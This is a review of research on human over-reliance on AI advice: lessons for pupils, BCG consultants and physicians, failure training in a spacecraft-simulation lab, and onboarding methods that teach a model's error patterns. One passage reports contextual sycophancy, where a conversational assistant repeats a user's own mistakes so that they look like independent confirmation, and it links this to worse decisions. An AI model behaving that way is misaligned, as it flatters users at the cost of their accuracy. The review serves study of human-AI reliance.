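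Pupils who took the workshop also seem to have been better at replacing a prompt they rejected. Control-group pupils scored about 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt than when they used it, while workshop pupils scored 1.6 points higher when they replaced one. If that difference is real, practice made unnecessary suspicion less harmful. Pupils who rejected a good prompt could write another that worked, whereas the Estonian pupils who rejected a good solution had no other to fall back on.

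These results are only informative if the two groups were alike before the workshop, and there are reasons to doubt that. The school assigned classes to the workshop by timetable, so a better science teacher in one of those classes could have made the workshop look effective. The analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for differences between classes, and the researchers had no earlier measure of science ability to compare. In addition, 27 pupils, more than a fifth of those who took the workshop, missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If weaker or less interested pupils were more likely to miss it, the workshop group's average would be higher even if nobody had learned anything. The 1.1-point difference in final scores is small enough for that to matter, but the gap in follow-up questions is much harder to explain this way.

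Practice did not help a group of management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues first released in 2023. The experiment used an old model, GPT-4, but it remains one of the largest to assign training at random. About half of the 758 participants, all consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a company's three brands the chief executive should invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

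Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 after a training session. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the session a prompt engineering overview, but it also covered GPT-4's errors. According to *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), it took about 30 minutes and began with good practice in using GPT-4, followed by a worked example. The consultants then tried GPT-4 on a similar case that they had just finished without it. Those about to tackle the brand problem also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for this kind of task.

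The session accurately warned these consultants about the type of problem they were about to face, but they did no better. It may have made them do worse, though the 10.6-point gap between the two groups with GPT-4 was significant only at the 10% level, so it could be chance. Candelon and colleagues wrote that the trained group did "considerably worse", and suggested that training had made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. That is possible, but the experiment didn't measure overconfidence.

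The time people spent is more informative. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes, those with GPT-4 took 31, and those with both GPT-4 and the training took 26. The difference between 31 and 26 minutes was statistically significant. On average, the warning did not lead people to spend longer on the problem. According to MIT Sloan, Dell'Acqua said that people using AI would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". Lack of motivation is an unlikely cause, because performance in the experiment could affect the consultants' annual bonuses.

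The other half of the consultants had to develop and market a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4, and there the training helped a little. Graders gave the trained group's work an average of 5.86 out of 10, compared with 5.68 for people who had GPT-4 but no training and 4.38 for those without AI. Neither this result nor the Estonian one suggests that people got better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. One would expect a small gain where the model is good and a possible loss where it is bad if the training made consultants use the model more readily for everything. The Estonian lesson seems to have made pupils less willing to use the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

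AI also made wrong recommendations more persuasive. Graders who didn't know the right brand rated recommendations written with GPT-4 as clearer and better supported, even when those recommendations were wrong. A manager who reviews such work can't rely on how clear and well supported it seems to judge whether the consultant trusted the AI too much.

### Errors that remain after longer training

Half an hour or two hours of training may be too short. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required at least 10 hours of instruction with hands-on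 practice.

The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the original, error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

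Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If both groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points.

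The trial can't show whether 20 hours of training works, because every participant had taken the training and the researchers randomised only the quality of the advice. To measure the effect of training, they would also have needed untrained physicians, some given error-free recommendations and some given flawed ones. If errors had lowered untrained physicians' scores by 30 points, compared with 14 for trained physicians, training would have prevented more than half the drop; if the drop had been 14 points in both groups, training would have prevented none of it. The trial shows only that a physician can take a substantial course and still be vulnerable to wrong advice. Two related trials have the same limitation, because all their participants were already trained in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 physicians, and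 *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested help during use, enrolled 72.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute that the trial demonstrates automation bias. They argue that the lower scores are the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter will also diagnose less well, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so its results can't rule out this explanation.

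The choice of control group strengthens the objection. No physicians worked without AI, so the 14-point gap is between physicians who received good advice and physicians who received partly bad advice. Some of that gap may reflect the extra help the control group received. If physicians would score 80% unaided, for example, then good advice raised scores by about five points and flawed advice lowered them by about seven, which is much less alarming than a loss of 14. Even a physician who spotted and ignored every error would have had less help than one in the control group.

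Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that people defer to machines in particular. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded people more often than human advisors did, before either had a track record. But GPT-5 may have argued better, and the participants were not physicians diagnosing patients. The dispute about the name matters less to a hospital deciding whether a course is enough than it does to researchers, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient either way, but it matters a great deal for what to teach. If physicians give a chatbot more weight than they would give a colleague, lessons about chatbots are a sensible remedy. If they would follow any plausible source, they need better habits for testing any suggested diagnosis.

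### Why the results differ

The Qazi trial provides no evidence on whether teaching helps, so the comparison covers only the three studies that had an untaught group with access to the same AI.

| | Teaching | Practice | Test | Poor AI material, taught and untaught | Good AI material, taught and untaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 4-minute text | None | At once | Accepted 49% and 56% of solutions | Accepted 63% and 81% of solutions |
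| Clerc and colleagues | 2-hour workshop | Judging answers, revising prompts | Two days later | Accepted 52% and 67% of prompts | Accepted 74% and 79% of prompts |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | 30-minute session | Using GPT-4 on a finished case | Straight afterwards | 60% and 71% got the case right | Quality 5.9 and 5.7 out of 10 |

The results of the two school studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Acceptance of poor material fell by 7 points in Estonia and 15 in France, and the Estonian confidence interval easily includes 15. Acceptance of good material fell by 18 points in Estonia and 5 in France, and the Estonian interval, from about 2 to 33, includes 5 as well. A single lesson with a modest effect on both kinds of material could have produced both sets of figures. The main open question is why the French results look better, and some of that may be due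 to luck or differences between classes.

The most important real difference between the studies is probably the outcome measured. Pupils in Estonia could reject a wrong puzzle solution only by noticing an error in the working or solving the puzzle themselves, whereas those in France could reject a bad prompt by noticing that it left out something on the exercise sheet on their desk. The French task is closer to checking a summary against a patient's chart. It also measures over-reliance less directly, because a pupil can accept a bad prompt and still reject the answer it produces. The French study therefore shows better habits in using a chatbot more clearly than it shows resistance to wrong answers.

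What users are taught matters too, though more detail isn't always enough. The Estonian pupils learned that ChatGPT makes unpredictable errors, which is a reason to be suspicious of every answer. Chiang and Yin's participants learned when a model was likely to do worse, and over-reliance fell. But the BCG consultants also learned when GPT-4 was likely to fail, and it made no apparent difference. They had a spreadsheet that seemed complete and an AI answer with a persuasive rationale, and the warning gave them no place to look for the mistake. An instruction to compare the AI's reasons with the interview notes might have helped more than a general caution, although nobody tested that.

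The success of training may depend on what people practise, not just whether they practise, because the consultants' training included practice and still failed. The French pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and deciding what to do next, as the test required. The consultants practised using GPT-4 on a case they had already solved, which teaches caution only if the model makes mistakes during the practice and they notice. Training that deliberately exposes users to failures is a different method with its own evidence.

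Forgetting can't explain the pattern. The French pupils took their test two days after the lesson and got the best results, while the others took theirs immediately. A fresh warning might even have contributed to the Estonian problem, if pupils who had just seen a page of ChatGPT's mistakes were unusually suspicious for the next 20 minutes. None of these studies tested people weeks or months later, when most use of an unlocked feature would take place.

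What users are told can also go out of date before they forget it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the next version of a model may be able to do a task that the current one can't. The Estonian lesson, from October 2024, used simple mathematics and logic as examples of what ChatGPT gets wrong, so pupils who still rely on it would now reject many correct answers.

Asking pupils what they learned would have been misleading in both school studies. Pupils who read the Estonian lesson reported knowing more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, and both differences were statistically significant. They did not report knowing more about its limitations, perhaps because they had already heard about them. An end-of-course survey would have suggested that the lesson was a success, even though these pupils rejected more than a third of the right answers. In France,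 pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had practically no correlation with their scores on the science problems (r = 0.01) and did not reliably predict whether they would reject bad prompts or ask follow-up questions.

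## Training by letting users experience failures

The BCG consultants saw an example of GPT-4 failing and heard a warning about it, but they may not have had the chance to rely on a wrong answer and find out afterwards. A trainer can give users that experience by letting them practice with a system that fails and then learn what they missed. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared this method with a plain warning long before chatbots, in experiments on people who supervised automated equipment.

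### The Berlin life-support simulation

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within their target ranges until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The aid can fail by missing a fault or by naming the wrong one.

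Participants can catch both failures by clicking to see the system's tank levels, flow rates and recent history. But each reading disappears after ten seconds, and participants also have to record a value every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so they have less time to check the aid.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who didn't follow the procedure. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use a diagnostic aid, and all heard that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it missed two of the ten. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the experimenter had them write down every fault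 and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th, misdiagnosed the 14th and handled the rest correctly.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

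Students who had experienced misses looked at more readings while there was no alarm (19.1 a minute, compared with 14.4 in the other group), which is how one finds a fault that the aid has missed. Both groups heard the warning, so the experiment shows how much experience added to it, but not whether the warning had any effect of its own.

The gap closed at the second miss, probably because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first. If so, failure training mainly lets people have their first bad surprise during practice. This matters a lot when the first real error could kill a patient, but much less when errors are frequent and do little harm.

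Experiencing failures in training is also more useful when users might never discover their first real error. In the simulation, an overlooked fault pushed a reading far outside its target range, but a lawyer gets no such signal when an invented citation gets past a court.

### One kind of failure at a time

Before the wrong diagnosis, every student had faced at least two faults that raised no alarm, including the fault immediately before it. Yet 74% followed the diagnosis. Students had learned from the missed alarms to watch the readings when there was no alarm, but not to check the diagnosis when there was one. On average, both groups checked 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of those readings, and the students who followed it had checked 49%.

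Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Participants who experienced these errors went on to check diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who only heard a warning. They did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

Such narrow learning has an advantage, because a user who distrusts only the function that failed is better calibrated than one who distrusts the whole system. But a trainer can't expect one memorable failure to make people generally vigilant, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function. A clinician who has caught an invented procedure in an AI assistant's summary may start to check the statements in summaries but still never look for omissions.

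### Looking without noticing

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested the effect of a wrong diagnosis on a larger group of 88 engineering students. All had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand and had heard a warning to cross-check the aid every time. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end.

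Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier, 9 followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference was statistically significant, though it is based on only 11 errors. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

An early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. In the longer session, students who had an early failure reported much less trust in the aid at first, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. Across the session, they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students without an early failure, and they did not take measurably longer to decide. A trainer who relied on a trust survey could easily have concluded that the training no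 longer had an effect.

Checking more readings was not always enough. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped some of the necessary readings, but 5 had looked at all of them. When Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, four of those five couldn't report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The fifth student remembered the contradictory evidence but had followed the aid anyway.

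*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same experiment and an earlier one. In the earlier experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about the same time as usual. Those who missed it seem to have looked at the readings without comparing them with the diagnosis. A log showing that users of an AI assistant opened the source document is therefore poor evidence that they checked the output.

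These experiments are encouraging, but they were small, and the participants were students in a simulation. Manzey and colleagues point out that habits which form over months or years at work had only hours to develop in the laboratory. The early failure and the final one were at most about two hours apart. In the same laboratory, 74% of students followed a wrong diagnosis in 2008, but only 20.4% of those without failure experience did in 2010. The skills test that students had to pass in 2010 may explain part of this difference, but such variation makes it hard to predict how much failure training would help with another tool.

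The Berlin students also had two advantages that users of AI assistants often lack. They could diagnose the faults without the aid, and the readings clearly contradicted every wrong diagnosis. A student who checked properly would therefore accept right diagnoses and reject wrong ones. When the evidence is less clear, seeing failures may make people suspicious without helping them decide what to reject.

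### More discerning, or only more distrustful

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 American adults watched a generative AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants predicted whether the tool would succeed on each diagram and then saw the result, so this part of the experiment is a reasonable model of a short training exercise.

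Afterwards, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth, so someone who didn't mind risk and thought the tool would succeed half the time should bid 25 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

Seeing more errors made people less willing to use the tool, but not by much. After the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, participants' bids corresponded to expected success rates of about 54%, 48% and 42%. Participants had to write their own prompts in the second part, so they had reason to expect less success than they had seen, and some may have bid low to avoid risk. Even so, their expectations differed by only about 12 points when the success rates they had seen differed by 40.

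Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, but found no reliable difference (23 cents compared with 25). An exploratory analysis suggests an exception among people who had seen five errors on simple diagrams, where those who rarely or never followed AI news bid 9 cents less than those who followed it often. Showing newcomers obvious errors may therefore be a risky way to introduce them to a tool.

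None of this shows whether participants became more discerning. They decided whether to use the tool before it produced anything, so they had no output to accept or reject. The main comparisons also average bids over all the new diagrams, so they don't show whether people who saw the tool fail on complex diagrams became wary of complex diagrams in particular.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), a study from Delft University of Technology, measured discernment directly. Its 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the task Schemmer and colleagues also used. The AI was a text classifier, not a chatbot. It gave a verdict and highlighted the ten words that contributed most to it. Participants judged ten reviews, first alone and then with this advice, which was right 80% of the time.

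Most participants then practiced "debugging" the AI on eight cases. They judged whether its verdict was right and corrected highlights that seemed misleading. After each case, they learned whether the verdict had been right and which corrections they had missed. The advice was wrong in half of the cases. A control group judged eight ordinary reviews without feedback. Finally, everyone judged ten more reviews with advice that was again right 80% of the time.

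| Participants who had debugging practice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after disagreeing | 38% | 30% |
| Switched to wrong advice after disagreeing | 36% | 39% |
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |

Participants became less willing to follow right advice but no less willing to follow wrong advice. Calculated from the averages, d′ went from about 0.05 before the practice to −0.25 after it, so if anything they got worse at telling right advice from wrong. Calling them "more distrustful" is only partly accurate, because general distrust should also have made them less willing to follow wrong advice.

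The evidence that debugging did harm is weaker than it looks in the table. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but the overall changes in reliance were not. He and colleagues also found no significant difference when they compared all the groups, including the one without debugging. Tiredness could explain some of the decline, since sessions averaged 51 minutes. It is clearer that debugging didn't produce the improvement the researchers had hoped for.

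It may have failed where the Berlin training worked for several reasons. The Berlin students could settle a doubtful diagnosis by looking at the readings, but a hotel review contains no fact that proves it fake. Even with guidelines for spotting fakes, the Delft participants' final answers were right only 64% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict from the classifier. They also thought the classifier was right in fewer than six cases out of ten, when it was right in eight. Showing more failures to people who already underestimate a system is the wrong way to correct them, and a practice session in which half the advice is wrong may reinforce their mistake.

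Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed public data from five studies, including one on judgements about art. Participants who held up better when the AI's advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A measure that looks only at wrong advice would miss this problem. The Berlin reports have this gap because they count how many students followed wrong diagnoses but not how many rejected right ones.

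### Building an exercise for an assistant

Failure training is most promising where users can check the output against something. Suppose that a hospital wants to prepare clinicians for an assistant that summarises charts and drafts messages to patients. Since experience of one failure may not protect against another, the trainer could begin by listing the failures that would cause harm and place at least one seeded error of each kind in the exercise:

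| Failure | Seeded error | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | The summary mentions a heart operation that never took place | Look for the operation note |
| Misreported fact | The summary gives a dose of 50 mg and the chart has 5 mg | Compare with the medication list |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a penicillin allergy | Open the allergy list even though the summary raises no concern |
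| Repeated user mistake | The clinician's question names the wrong kidney and the answer does too | Compare the question itself with the chart |
| Wrong action | A draft message is addressed to another patient with the same surname | Read the recipient's details before sending |

Omissions are easy to forget because they leave nothing on the screen to correct. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, distinguishes errors of wrong advice, which it links to automation bias, from errors of missing advice, which it links to complacency. An exercise made up only of false statements would train users only for wrong advice.

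A more specific problem with conversational assistants is that they can repeat a user's mistakes in their advice, which can look to the user like independent confirmation. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival scenario with an assistant's help. The more of a person's own mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse their final ranking tended to be.

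The exercise also needs plenty of correct output. If 5% of the assistant's real answers contain an error, users would need to review about 100 of them to see five errors, which is too many for a short course. A set of 25 answers with five errors is more practical, but its error rate is 20%. The trainer should tell users how often the assistant fails in real use, so they don't expect errors as often as in the exercise.

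It makes sense to begin the exercise with several correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a useful model, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%, so senior staff would need the exercise too.

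Showing users several correct answers first may also prevent a bad first impression. In the Delft study, 14 of the 60 participants who saw the classifier's strengths first later scored above 80%, compared with 9 of the 58 who saw its weaknesses first. The difference is too small to be reliable, but starting with strengths takes no extra effort.

Users should decide whether to accept each answer and then learn whether they were right. Jones and colleagues found that, without feedback, a consistently wrong assistant was about as persuasive as a consistently right one, so the exercise can't rely on users to notice errors on their own. The feedback should cover correct answers that users rejected as well as errors that they missed, because users who are told only about missed errors could appear to do well by rejecting everything.

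The Berlin students who opened the readings but missed the problem could truthfully say that they had checked. This suggests that an exercise should require users to report what they found. Instead of "Did you check the chart?", it could ask what dose the chart gives or which note records the operation. A user who has to type "5 mg" beside a summary that lists 50 mg is much more likely to notice the conflict.

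In some cases, users could give their own judgement before seeing the assistant's answer. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, recommends that clinicians practise making an independent first assessment and train on simulations with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. The review does not test whether this combination works. A first answer from the user also lets trainers calculate RAIR and RSR.

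Since none of these experiments tested the whole design on a chatbot, a hospital should try it on some of its staff before making it compulsory. A comparison group could receive only the warning, as in Berlin. Both groups would then work through new cases, some several weeks later, and the seeded errors would also serve as test items. If the trained group accepts fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, the trainer should first check whether the practice cases gave users enough evidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

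## Teaching users where a particular model fails

Onboarding teaches users the strengths and weaknesses of a particular system before they use it. Trainers can base the exercises on a record of that system's errors. If the record shows that a model is usually wrong about plants and right about politics, users can learn this pattern. The method works only if the errors fall into groups that people can recognise before they know the right answer.

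Without onboarding, users guess at a model's weak spots from whatever answers they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people judging whether a model would get one question right, before and after they saw its answer to another. People generalised in fairly predictable ways, which can mislead them. For example, one model might do all arithmetic correctly but nothing else, while another does the same arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is better, but a user who sees it solve advanced problems may trust it with all of mathematics and end up with more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

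### From an error record to a lesson

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the production of lessons and tested the result on users:

1. Collect cases with known answers. For each one, record or estimate the AI's answer, a person's answer without the AI, and whether people with access to the AI would use it.
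2. Find groups of similar cases in which people should change what they do, by using the AI where they now ignore it or ignoring it where they now use it.
3. Describe each group in words.
4. Let users practise on a case from each group and tell them how they did.
5. Test them on new cases without feedback.

To find the groups, a program turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. A group consists of all the cases within a certain distance of a central point. Each group comes with a rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", and the algorithm looks for the group N with the largest gain:

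G(N) = errors people now make in N − errors they would make in N if they followed the rule

It then recalculates the gains as if users had learned this rule, and searches for the next group. A group can't be too small or too large, enough of its cases must call for the same action, and its gain must reach a minimum.

Suppose that a hospital has a record of 60 drug questions, and ignore the limits on size and consistency:

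| Group | Questions | AI right | Staff right alone | Current habit | Better rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 30 | 28 | 18 | Ignore the AI | Use it | 10 |
| Dose conversions | 20 | 8 | 17 | Use the AI | Ignore it | 9 |
| Children's doses (8 of the 20 conversions) | 8 | 2 | 7 | Use the AI | Ignore it | 5 |
| Rare side effects | 10 | 4 | 3 | Use the AI | None | 0 |

The algorithm first picks drug interactions, where staff should use the AI more. A course that covered only the AI's errors would leave out this most valuable lesson. The algorithm then picks dose conversions. Once staff have learned to ignore the AI for all conversions, a lesson on children's doses would add nothing. The algorithm never picks rare side effects, even though the AI gets 60% of them wrong, because staff do even worse on their own.

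An LLM describes each group by summarising what distinguishes 15 cases inside it from five outside it. The algorithm then searches for counterexamples, such as a case outside the group that fits the description, and prompts the LLM for a better description. In one example, a group of photos showed empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the algorithm found a busy city street as a counterexample, the LLM added that the highway was clear.

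*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes an earlier method that teaches through examples and lets users write the descriptions. It assumes that people facing a new case recall a similar one from training and do what was right there, or follow their old habits if no training case is similar enough. To choose the examples, an algorithm tries each possible case with different limits on how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. It keeps the combination that would prevent the most errors, then repeats the search for the next example.

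Choosing one case at a time like this may miss the best set, but the researchers proved that it achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the error reduction of the best set of the same size. The proof requires that all the cases a lesson covers call for the same action, and that people learn as the model assumes.

### Learning a lesson and applying it

Real users learned less reliably. In the 2021 experiment, crowd workers answered questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and could let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty participants each answered nine teaching cases. After each answer, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, followed by two contrasting cases and the most characteristic words of similar questions. They then wrote down a rule for when to use the AI. The test had 15 new questions, and participants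 could see their own rules but not the AI's answers.

Half the participants (25 of 50) wrote the right lessons, for example that the AI is bad at questions about plants. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about something other than the topic, and 11 wrote irrelevant ones. When the teaching cases came from a different method and participants got less help generalising from them, only 14 of 50 found the right lessons.

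The test score measured how many words an answer shared with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Taught participants who learned the right lessons averaged 62.8, and those who didn't averaged 53.5. This gap may overstate the value of the lessons, because people who pay more attention probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. The taught group as a whole averaged 58.2, almost the same as an untaught group, which averaged 57.6. But the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

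Even participants who had written the right lessons often failed to apply them. The AI was always right or always wrong on a given topic, so anyone who applied the lessons consistently should have scored close to 100 on the questions they let it answer, except perhaps on the two topics the teaching left out. These participants scored 53.4 on the questions they gave the AI, while the AI averaged 46.7 over the whole test. The figures imply that they used the AI for about 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong.

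The simulated AI made the lessons unusually easy to learn. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined a real question-answering model and found only a few small groups of errors. One group had a recognisable theme: questions that asked what two people or things had "in common". Another had clearly worse results, but the researchers could see no theme in it. Using a simulation let them check whether participants had learned the right lesson, but the experiment gives little evidence about how many real models fail in patterns this clear.

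### Traffic lights and exam questions

The 2023 experiments used real models. In one, participants judged whether blurred photos of roads contained a traffic light. The AI gave its answer with a confidence score and drew a box around any light it found. In the other, participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old.

| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | MMLU |
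|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points but had no additional effect on MMLU. Everyone, including the "no onboarding" group, first read a card about the AI's accuracy. For the traffic lights, the card listed accuracy as 78% overall, 90% for images with more than five lights, and 62% for images with one to four. The 5.4-point gain was therefore on top of some basic information about where the model fails.

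The cause of the gain is less certain. In each lesson, participants judged an image, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then saw a description of the group it came from, the accuracy of people and the AI in that group, and a gallery of similar images. They later repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Other participants only practised with feedback, on groups found by a different algorithm, and got 80.4% right. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this was not significantly better than no onboarding, and take this as a sign that their lessons did more than familiarise people with the task. But the difference between 82.6% and 80.4% could easily be due to chance.

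The descriptions probably didn't help much, because they were vague. One described city streets and highways "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which could fit almost any photo taken from a car. The practice, the feedback or the galleries seem more likely to have helped. The MMLU descriptions were much clearer, for example "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience", yet teaching them made no difference.

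Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference between the tasks. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people on MMLU, while people and the AI were about equally good at finding traffic lights. GPT-3.5's answers also came with one-sentence explanations, which often indicated that the model couldn't determine the right option, so users had a warning even without onboarding. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either. The accuracy gap limits what lessons about the AI's errors can achieve, because users who learn to ignore the AI on a subject gain nothing if they are less accurate on it themselves.

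### Whether there are patterns to find

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons why the MMLU lessons had failed. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's errors had no patterns worth teaching. To check, they used two measures:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

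If ten of a model's 50 errors fall in a group that also contains 20 right answers, the group has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5. Stringham's team treated a ratio of at least 0.5 as high enough to teach. They used existing labels to group questions by subject in MMLU and by skill in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems.

| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
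|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |

Teachable patterns exist, but they may account for only a small share of a model's errors. Someone who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would still get no warning of 89% of its errors. In MMLU mathematics, GPT-3.5's five groups were all five subjects, so the lesson amounts to not using it for mathematics. More capable models may also have fewer patterns to teach. GPT-4o had one group and GPT-3.5 had five, while Claude 3 Opus had four and the smaller Claude 3 models, Sonnet and Haiku, had seven each. This comparison covers only five models, all old, and the MathCAMPS counts leave out one skill with 0% accuracy.

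At the threshold error ratio of 0.5, a user who obeys the rule "do not use the AI for this" rejects two right answers for every wrong one, which helps only if the user alone would be right more than two-thirds of the time. The gain in the 2023 algorithm accounts for the user's own ability, but coverage and error ratio don't.

Another possible reason for the failure is that the algorithm described the patterns badly. Stringham's team tested four methods on the groups they already knew about, and had an LLM rate how well the descriptions matched on a scale from 1 to 5. A 4 meant that a description captured the main concepts, and a 3 meant that it missed significant details. The 2023 algorithm never averaged above 3.25. A much simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5.

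Bad descriptions could therefore explain part of the MMLU result. However, the ratings only measure whether a method finds known patterns. A method could score well and still produce several false patterns, and users who learned those would reject good answers. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to compare everything the methods produce.

### Predicting errors or getting the right answer

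The 2023 experiments judged onboarding by team accuracy, the share of correct answers that people reached with the AI's help. Stringham's team argue that this measure can hide successful teaching. A user who recognises that the AI is probably wrong may still follow it for lack of a better idea, or may reject its answer but be unable to find the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that participants who rejected a wrong AI suggestion got the right answer only 28.9% of the time on a set of 122 low-confidence questions.

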